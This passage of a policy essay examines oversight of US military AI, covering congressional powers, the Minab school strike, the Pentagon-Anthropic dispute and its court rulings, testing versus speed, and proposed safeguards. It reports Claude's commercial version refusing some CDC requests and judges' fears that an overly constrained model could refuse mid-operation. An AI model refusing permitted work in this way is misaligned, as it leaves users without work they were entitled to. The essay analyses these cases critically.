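- **Money.** Congress can refuse to pay for a system, or pay only if the Pentagon meets a condition. It can't easily use this power against a careless use of a system that it otherwise wants.
- **Reporting duties.** A law can order the Pentagon to report on a subject by a certain date, but the Pentagon can miss the date, as the test office did with its report on the effects of its reorganisation.
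- **Hearings.** Committees can question officials in person and demand documents by subpoena. The majority party normally controls both.
- **Audits.** GAO can spend months inside a department and publish what it finds, such as the empty posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI team, but it can't make anyone fill them.

The strike on the school at Minab tested some of these powers. In March 2026, 46 of the 100 senators and more than 120 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives signed letters about it. No full answer appears to be public. The letters had no legal force. The signatories were also a minority in both chambers, so they could not have won a vote on their own.

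Congress learned a little more by asking in person. In May, Admiral Cooper acknowledged the link to an American missile, but that didn't explain why the building was on the target list or what Centcom's staff had expected Maven to check.

### The yearly defence law

Congress most often gives the Pentagon orders on AI through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create a cross-department team to assess the AI models it uses and develop common standards for judging them. It also sets up a steering committee to study more advanced AI and requires the Pentagon to keep models from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems.

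Common standards could help a buyer who doesn't know what to test. But the new team and committee are part of the Pentagon, so they add expertise rather than outside oversight. The provision on the test office's budget does more for oversight, because that office also reports to Congress.

The NDAA for 2027 could weaken oversight if it keeps the Senate's plan for a robotics command that tests its own weapons. The plan won't become law unless both chambers agree on one text and the president signs it, which in recent years has happened in the second half of December. A Senate bill would also address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Reports from suppliers would give Congress a source of information besides the Pentagon.

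Britain's Parliament has tried a broader approach. In 2023 a special committee of the House of Lords spent most of a year on AI in weapon systems, took evidence in public and published a report, *Proceed with Caution*. Among other things, the committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. By convention the government answers such reports in writing. It did so in early 2024 but did not adopt a definition. Such an inquiry gets a reply more reliably than an American letter does, but neither can force a change of policy. This one also examined policy in general, so it would not have uncovered one out-of-date record in a target database.

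### How the Anthropic dispute began

A supplier can see some things that a legislature can't, because it built the model. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude is the best public test of whether a supplier can act on that knowledge. Much of the record comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts both sides agreed on.

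US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at that time.

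In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

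The two sides also disagreed about how the limits would work in practice. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions in December, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. But the record doesn't show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

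On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have implied that the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

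Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred everyone who does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside defence. Both men allowed a transition of up to six months, so the Pentagon could keep using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the next day.

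Anthropic received notices on 4 March designating it a risk under two laws. The same day, Michael told the company by email that he thought the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. They did not reach one, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C.

### The ruling in California

One designation relied on a 2010 law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin provisionally blocked this designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She held that the law targets covert acts such as hacking, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on certain contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had penalized the company without first giving it a chance to respond.

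Her order is useful evidence of how the Pentagon judged the risk. The case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the company could do neither. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't access it or see what users type into it. It can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations. The government later abandoned the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

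If Michael believed what he wrote, an expert could have corrected the mistake before it became the basis for a serious decision. But Lin thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext. If they were, better knowledge would have made no difference, because Hegseth had already decided.

The Pentagon also skipped checks that might have slowed the decision. Its own rules require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the same time. He told the court that his office had taken over this work for AI after the reorganisations of 2025, but the rules had apparently not changed. The law also requires the defence secretary to tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed none, and Congress did not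 ask for more, so the reporting requirement achieved little.

### The ruling in Washington

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend this designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in the supply of military AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

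The majority's argument depended on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product's design or operation in a way that disrupts how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if the company does so openly and with good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

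The majority also thought the Pentagon had a practical reason to worry. Built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The opinion describes the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). This danger is real, since a refusal at the wrong moment can get people killed, as can a wrong answer.

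The evidence that it would happen with the military's version of Claude seems weaker. The example the government used in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. That model refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military version had fewer restrictions, and testers could look for unwanted refusals before approving it.

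The two courts differed on several points.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What makes it a risk | Sabotage or similar hostile acts | Manipulating how the product works, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Errors of procedure | Serious | Harmless |
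| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The Washington judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because the two laws have different definitions. Those definitions explain how Anthropic's conduct could be a risk under one law but not the other. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging what the same few officials did in the same few days.

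Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse's summary describes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a risk, but that was the majority's view, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not". She had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

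At the same hearing Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box". She and Katsas suggested that the model's unpredictability helped justify the Pentagon's caution. Deeks sees the same opacity as a reason to check the government more closely. Opacity is also a weak reason for singling out one supplier, because the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model. The argument would apply equally to the models the Pentagon is buying in place of Claude.

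### Where the case stands

The Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The California ruling blocks Hegseth's wider order, so a company that makes engines for the Air Force can still use Claude in work unrelated to its defence contracts. The government was expected to appeal against that ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but it is unclear whether it has done so.

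On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, preferably with all its judges. The Vanguard USA reports that the company accuses the majority of turning a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and left it out of the other.

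The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

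Neither court decided whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough to control a weapon. They also did not decide which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful, and until someone does, a promise to stick to "all lawful uses" means little. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act remains untested, so it is unclear whether he could force a company to supply a model without its safety limits. The D.C. Circuit did say that the president and the defence secretary should weigh the risks of using or restricting such models.

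### Can a company's terms replace public oversight?

The democratic objection to Anthropic's position is strong. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If a company could decide which lawful operations its software may support, the armed forces would depend on the opinions of someone nobody elected. Another company might use the same power for worse reasons, such as refusing to support an ally it dislikes.

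Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably choose targets is a technical question, and Anthropic has probably studied Claude's failures more than anyone in the Pentagon has. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier that warns about its product's limits isn't making military policy. But whether the government should be free to analyse Americans' data on a huge scale is mostly a question about rights, on which a software company has no special authority.

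Even on weapons, the supplier has only part of the knowledge needed for a sensible decision. It may know how often the model misreads an image, but the officials know more about how good the other sensors are and how many soldiers would die if nobody used it. The fight over contract terms gave each side a reason to hide its doubts from the other. A supplier that has watched the Pentagon punish a competitor may be less willing to disclose a weakness in its own model.

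Contract terms are also a poor way to enforce limits on use. Lin found that Anthropic can't enforce its military usage policy through the technology and can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. If an officer broke the rules on a classified network, the company would probably learn of it only from a leak. Training the model to refuse certain requests is more effective, but the D.C. Circuit treated that practice as manipulation.

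Anthropic's two restrictions also covered only a small part of military AI. They would not have stopped the analyst from asking a chatbot about a Chinese ship, or prevented the use of Claude in Maven to rank targets for people to approve. The output of a model used within all of Anthropic's terms could still have been based on the old record that put the school at Minab on a target list.

A refusal by one supplier also does little if others agree to the same work. Patel doubted in 2025 that AI companies would restrain national-security agencies, since the companies were pushing hard for those agencies to use more AI. Anthropic showed that a company sometimes will, and estimated that this could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the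 Pentagon within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

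## Is slow adoption more dangerous than weak oversight?

Checks take time, and people can die because a tool arrives late as well as because it is faulty. If software that spots incoming drones spends an extra year in testing, soldiers may die in attacks that it would have detected.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth makes the official version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which he issued on 9 January 2026. He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the United States leads but must move faster to stay ahead. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "imperfect alignment", which could mean that a model doesn't quite do what its users intend or that offices haven't all agreed on a plan.

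The strategy sets up seven projects, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months. GenAI.mil is one of them. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

Hegseth also lists the obstacles he wants removed, including rules on testing, data sharing, contracting and security approval. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Its power presumably extends to the Pentagon's own manuals on testing AI, but not to the test office's legal duties. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks". According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, who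 oversees the board, has likewise argued that the Pentagon has historically used too little AI.

In his memo, Hegseth doesn't name a rival country or a useful tool that some procedure blocked, or argue directly that delay leads to deaths. A supporter could make a better case than he did. Soldiers can't learn to use a new system on the day a war begins, and the Iran war began seven weeks after the memo. By then the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had been practising with the Maven Smart System for more than four years. Ordinary buying can also be very slow, and some Veterans Affairs contracts took two years to award. People also make deadly mistakes without AI, so keeping the old way of working is not a safe default.

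### What China is trying to buy

The best public evidence on how fast a rival is adopting military AI comes from *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026). They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (notices inviting companies to bid) that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They then studied those related to command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

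The PLA wants software that predicts unrest and political tensions from news and social media, and software that supports targeting. Many of its requests are for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Others are for ways to make and detect deepfakes. One describes a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.

A request shows that somebody in the PLA wants such a system, but it doesn't show that a company built it or that it works. Most of the budgets were small, which suggests the projects were experiments, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They had no access to classified documents, so the PLA may have more advanced projects. They did not count requests by task. Outsiders can't easily check their interpretation because the documents are no longer online.

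The schedules give Hegseth's argument some support. Suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, much less than under a two-year American contract. But a fairer comparison for these small projects is the 18th Airborne Corps' work on Maven, which ran in 90-day cycles and was at least as quick.

China's reasons for buying decision-support software are also a poor argument for copying it. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees the software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. An officer who needs software because his judgment is poor is also poorly equipped to notice when the software is wrong. The PLA could therefore adopt AI quickly and make worse decisions, which would be dangerous for its opponents too.

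Faster buying is also only one possible response. The researchers draw seven implications for the United States, and only one, rapid experimentation together with responsible adoption, concerns acquisition. The others include deceiving Chinese sensors, keeping export controls on chips, and talking to China about how both sides use decision-support systems.

### Time and staff saved

The claim that 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from a 2024 study by CSET. Its researchers interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and attended one exercise in June 2023. Most of the interviewees had helped to build or use the system, so they had reasons to think well of it. The study also compares a war with exercises in which soldiers fired live rounds at practice targets.

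The saving is probably real, even if its true size is much smaller. Staff could make a mistake at every step they did by hand, so software that carries the same record from one step to the next can prevent some errors as well as save time.

Maven helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. That comparison measures only how many targets were struck. American missiles hit the school at Minab that day, and the Pentagon has not published how many other targets were mistakes.

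Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. That might be enough time to approve a strike on a tank that three sensors have already identified, but it would not be enough to find out whether a building has become a school.

There is even less evidence for better strategic warning, meaning earlier notice of a crisis or attack. The PLA's requests show that it wants such forecasts, and the experiments on AI advice suggest that models can sometimes help people predict events. Neither measures how often an armed force's software gave a correct warning that its analysts would have missed. Probasco and colleagues also warn that if China relies on software to interpret world events, American leaders will find it harder to predict how Beijing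 will read their signals in a crisis.

### Could better identification spare civilians?

The humanitarian argument for military AI is that people often mistake civilians for fighters, so a machine that distinguished between them more accurately could save many lives. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

That figure appears in CNA (2018), a report on autonomous weapons by Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation. Lewis gave no source for it. In JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the Joint Staff, he had called misidentification "the primary cause" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan but gave no percentage. He cited the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), which Sarah Sewall of Harvard University led and for which he was the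 lead analyst.

The 2010 team visited Afghanistan twice that year and warned that some of its data were of mixed quality or did not exist. Reliable counts of civilian casualties, which include the wounded, began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. The "about half" figure therefore can't describe the whole war. It is safer to treat it as an experienced analyst's estimate for the incidents he and his colleagues examined.

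The problem was clearly serious. In 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men and killed one of them. But better recognition would not have prevented every such mistake. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, analysts watching a drone's video correctly told its crew that there were children in a group of vehicles. The crew did not pass this on to the troops deciding whether to attack, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties. The analyst's note about the school at Minab was lost in much the same way.

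In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) propose software that could warn operators when new people have entered the target area or when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they were following. Software could also compare the latest picture with the one that planners used to estimate the danger to civilians, or look for a red cross on a roof. Australia's armed forces have tested the red-cross detection in field experiments, but the other tools were mostly proposals.

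The authors think such tools might have averted the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul. The military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). Software would have needed a second camera or a wider view to detect the children.

More accurate identification also saves lives overall only if armed forces do not use it to attack much more often. Suppose 100 strikes cause 10 civilian casualties, 5 of them through misidentification. A tool that prevents half of the misidentifications cuts the total to 7.5. If the tool also lets commanders carry out a third more strikes, the total returns to 10. With ten times as many strikes, it would be 75. More strikes might still save lives by ending a war sooner, but that depends on much more than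 how well software recognises people.

Armed forces would also have to want this benefit. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to acquire tools to protect civilians. None of the seven projects in Hegseth's strategy has protecting civilians as a stated aim, although it also has classified annexes.

### How ignorance wastes useful tools

Officials who don't understand AI can reject tools that work, as some may have done when they wrongly believed that Directive 3000.09 banned autonomous weapons. But there seems to be no public case in which officials rejected a specific tool out of ignorance and it later proved useful.

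The evidence that expertise helps is better. CSET credits much of Maven's success in the 18th Airborne Corps to two colonels, Drew Cukor and Joe O'Callaghan, who understood military operations, AI and government contracting. Cukor had once supervised acquisition officers, and people who worked on the project said his contracting strategy made quick experiments possible. O'Callaghan could set goals for each 90-day cycle instead of writing fixed requirements years ahead, and the project could drop companies and bring in new ones.

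CSET chose this project because it succeeded, so the study can't show how many projects with equally capable leaders failed. Flexibility can also have drawbacks, as NGA's Maven officials found when they could not enforce weekly deliveries.

Officials can also buy a tool that does not suit its purpose, as FEMA did with damage-assessment software that struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. Or they can use a general chatbot for a specialist's job, like the analyst who asked one about a Chinese ship's cargo. That question needed a tool or a person that could tell nuclear equipment from ordinary industrial goods. A chatbot will answer fluently even when its answer is poor, so a user without expertise cannot tell from the reply that it was the wrong tool.

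Hegseth's strategy could make this worse. The CDAO has to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect the mission, and funding will largely depend on these measures. Usage is easier to measure than effects on a mission, and if officials give it more weight, a popular chatbot could win money over a specialised tool that 50 analysts use to much greater effect. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI also risk a funding review under the strategy, which gives commanders a reason to include AI whether or not it helps.

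### Do checks slow adoption?

GAO and Owen Daniels of Georgetown think responsible practice helps adoption, but GAO's audits did not test this. The nearest thing to evidence is a GAO survey, reported by Military Times, in which six of ten Pentagon organisations said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the Responsible AI tenets. Their answers are opinions about applying the tenets and don't show that organisations that follow them field useful systems sooner.

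Better evidence comes from Afghanistan, though it doesn't involve AI. From 2009 the NATO-led coalition tracked civilian casualties, trained its troops to avoid them and tightened its rules on air strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. JCOA found no apparent negative effect on the mission and no increase in casualties among the coalition's own forces. Lewis and his colleagues had advised the coalition on these changes, so they were partly judging their own work, and other aspects of the war also changed in those years. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more care always makes a force less effective.

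The tracking worked without holding up operations. Analysts calculated a simple rate for each type of operation:

rate of civilian harm = strikes that harmed civilians / all strikes

The rate of harmful strikes can rise even when their total falls. If strikes fall from 200 to 100 a month while harmful strikes fall only from 10 to 8, the rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent. In January 2011 the analysts noticed the rates getting worse for several types of operation. They warned the coalition's headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rates came down again.

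The 18th Airborne Corps checked Maven in a similar way. Testers took part in the corps's exercises, and each 90-day cycle ended with soldiers using the new version. When the weather changed, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse and worked with the developers to improve it, without having to withdraw Maven.

Checking a model while it is in use therefore adds little delay, but it requires staff, and Hegseth has cut both the test office and the staff who work on civilian harm. Each version must also stay in use long enough to study. If suppliers release new models often and the CDAO meets its target of adopting each one within 30 days, a unit that tests in 90-day cycles may receive two or three new models before it has finished testing the first.

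Some checks have to be done before a system is used, even though they will delay adoption. Monitoring finds a fault only after it has occurred, which is acceptable when a chatbot formats a memo badly but not when an air-defence system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. Security approval also has to come before a system handles secret data, because a leak can't be undone.

### When urgency justifies more risk

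A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that software for detecting drones would save four soldiers a month, and that testing it takes two months. Waiting costs eight lives. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 30 people before anyone noticed it, and that the test has an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault. On average the test saves:

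0.20 × 0.80 × 30 = 4.8 lives

The commander should use the software now. But if the unit is next to a busy airport and the fault could kill 150 people, testing would save 24 lives on average, and the commander should test first. Good monitoring strengthens the case for early use, because if troops would notice the fault after 10 deaths instead of 30, testing would save only 1.6 lives on average.

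Nobody will know these numbers exactly, and a weak buyer will know them least because it lacks the expertise to estimate the chance of a hidden fault. The calculation also assumes that the software works as well as its supplier claims. If it would save one soldier a month instead of four, waiting would lead to only two more deaths, and the test would be worth the delay even in the first case.

The harm from waiting depends most on whether anyone is attacking. In peacetime the drone software saves nobody, so two months of testing does almost no harm unless a war begins in the meantime. Hegseth told officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war". This is sensible advice about preparing early, since war with Iran did follow, but it is a bad rule for deciding whether to skip tests, because officials who follow it will assume that delay is harmful when it may not be. Peace is also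 the best time for slow work such as correcting old target records.

Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September of their "growing concern" that agencies were putting faster adoption ahead of governance, Military Times reports. The Pentagon's existing Directive 3000.09 handles urgent cases more carefully, because its waivers leave testing and legal review in place. Hegseth's strategy doesn't require the Barrier Removal Board to keep either safeguard when it grants waivers. Nor does it require the board to explain its waivers or let them expire when the emergency ends. By contrast, an official who refuses the CDAO's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days.

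## What institutions would close the gaps?

Monitoring can make early use of AI safer, but it requires people with access to the system and the power to act on what they find. Six remedies would partly meet these needs: technical staff, independent testers, better contracts, labels on AI-assisted intelligence, incident reports and advisers for Congress.

### Technical staff in buying offices and commands

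The armed services could put engineers or data scientists in the offices that buy AI and in the commands that use it. Without these specialists, the buying offices have to rely on the supplier's claims. The specialists would need to see the contract and the test data before the purchase, and buyers and commanders should have to answer their objections in writing, because the objections would otherwise be easy to ignore.

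The number of people needed depends on how long a review takes. As an illustration, suppose that one review takes two weeks and that a reviewer works 44 weeks a year. Each reviewer can then do 22 reviews a year. Reviewing 300 projects once a year would take:

300 / 22 = 13.6, or about 14 reviewers

Three reviewers, as many people as the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had in February, could cover 66 projects a year if they did nothing else. Each project would wait about four and a half years for its turn. Other assumptions change the answer a good deal:

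| Work to be done each year | Reviews | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 projects, once each | 300 | 14 |
| All 378 AI uses the Pentagon has counted, once each | 378 | 18 |
| 300 projects, after each of four model updates | 1,200 | 55 |

Review time should depend on what the software does, since two weeks would be far too short for software that ranks targets but far longer than a tool that formats memos needs. Varying the time need not take more reviewers. If 60 of the 300 projects got eight weeks each and the other 240 got two days each, the work would still need about 14 reviewers. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $3.5 million a year, or about 1 per cent of what Hegseth expected to save by shrinking the test office.

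The 18th Airborne Corps had two colonels who understood both AI and contracting. Britain has a more formal model. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes early success with working-level "Responsible AI officers" in military units. Like a unit's safety officer, they pass on guidance, report incidents and can raise problems with someone senior.

The main objection to hiring AI experts is that they are scarce and can earn more at an AI company. ARI, an advocacy group that wants ambitious adoption of AI by the Pentagon, complained that a draft of the defence law for 2027 lacked strong policies for attracting them. The Pentagon could at least find the experts it already employs by labelling AI jobs in its personnel databases, as GAO recommended in 2023.

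### Testers whose results others accept

Independent testers are free of the pressures on technical staff inside a programme office, who share its deadlines and usually have a boss who wants the project to succeed. The Pentagon's test office is the natural place for them because it already reports to Congress. Restoring the office to its size before the 2025 cuts would take about 60 more civilians. The testers would need security clearances, test data the supplier has never seen, and the power to delay a system until any serious fault is fixed.

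The usual objection is that testing takes too long. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer who wants to make Hegseth's faster timetable workable, argues in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that some of the delay comes from repeating work. Each armed service decides for itself how much evidence it needs before it trusts an AI system, and none has to accept another's results. Suppose the Air Force has certified software that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy would have to start again, and it wouldn't even be required to read the Air Force's evidence.

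Courtney writes that approving software for a military network also routinely takes three to six months, far longer than Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. The Barrier Removal Board deals with these obstacles only one at a time, after they arise. Courtney proposes a permanent certification scheme with several tiers that would let the services accept one another's models more easily.

This would probably save time without losing much safety, provided that the services share their full test results and not just whether a system passed. A drone that passed its tests in the desert should not be cleared to fly over farmland without further testing. A second tester who had the full results could see that nobody had tested it over farmland and run only those tests.

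The rules also need to specify when an updated model must be retested. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after a substantial change, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that the directive does not define which model updates are substantial. A supplier who replaces a model every two months could therefore call each change minor. One fix could be to run every new version through a fixed set of cases and require a full retest if its answers change on more than, say, 2 per cent of them. For targeting software, a single new mistake involving a school or hospital should be enough to require a full retest.

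Governments' AI security institutes can help with testing methods, but the US institute, CAISI, leads only unclassified evaluations, so it can't replace testers who see the classified version in use. In June 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee filed an amendment that would require the Pentagon to recommend ways to improve its AI testing and to publish an unclassified summary (House Rules Committee, 2026). Although a report can't replace testing, the summary would restore a little of the information the public lost when the test office's annual reports went offline.

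### Contracts that let the buyer look inside

Testers can't use data that a supplier has no duty to hand over. The cheapest time to get that access is before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale. Contracting officers could use a standard set of terms that covers:

- **Test access.** Government testers may examine the model, its specifications and a description of its training data, both before the purchase and after each update.
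- **Notice of updates.** The supplier warns users before it replaces a model and keeps the old version available until they have tested the new one.
- **Data rights.** The government may give its labelled images and the model's outputs to another company that takes over the work.
- **Records.** The supplier keeps logs that investigators can read after an error.

Such terms would require few extra staff at the Pentagon, since its lawyers could write them once. Its October template on "ideological neutrality" shows that it can issue standard AI clauses. Courtney also suggests an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, data and other components in a system. If a component turned out to be faulty, every office could check whether its own software contained it.

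Congress may settle part of the data-rights question. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) reports that both chambers' versions of the 2027 defence bill would make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights generally let the government share a supplier's data with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use. Field notes that the Senate's version is narrower and does not address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. This could be a serious omission for AI, because the contractor often builds its product around another company's model.

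Suppliers can reasonably object that a model and its training data may be most of what a company owns, and that if the government can pass them to a competitor, the company will charge more or decline to bid. The Pentagon could meet much of this objection by asking for access to inspect them rather than a copy to keep. Contract terms matter even more when software is rented, because a buyer whose subscription ends may have nothing left to test or hand to a successor. Tech Policy Press has criticised Congress for not addressing the spread of software subscriptions in surveillance and targeting, and gives the Maven Smart System as an example.

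### Labels on AI-assisted intelligence

If the report about the Chinese ship had carried a label, readers could have known that its main claim came from a chatbot. The Director of National Intelligence could require labels across the intelligence agencies by amending existing standards for analysis, and the Pentagon could do the same for its commands. Enforcement would need little more than occasional audits to compare reports with their writers' chatbot logs.

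A 2025 amendment proposed by Representative Joe Neguse and published by the House Rules Committee called for AI recommendations to be either understandable to people or "clearly marked" as coming from a black-box algorithm, with labels that all relevant staff could see.

A useful label would apply to a particular claim. For the ship, it might have read: "A chatbot inferred the nuclear link from the cargo list. No specialist has checked it." A general label such as "AI contributed to this report" would soon appear on almost everything, since analysts use chatbots to correct grammar and shorten paragraphs. Readers would learn to ignore it, as officers at Centcom may have learned to ignore warnings about old target records.

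The UK Ministry of Defence put its own label at the end of its 2025 report, stating that humans wrote the text, AI tools helped with spelling and summaries, and people reviewed the results. This is better than just mentioning AI because it separates harmless uses from ones that could introduce a mistake. But it doesn't identify which passages came from AI-written summaries, and a commander deciding whether to board a ship would want to know that.

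Analysts might hide their use of AI if labelled reports get a worse reception. Labels also don't help readers who lack the time or knowledge to question a claim. But they take so little effort to add that even a small benefit would justify them.

### Incident reports that reach other units

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

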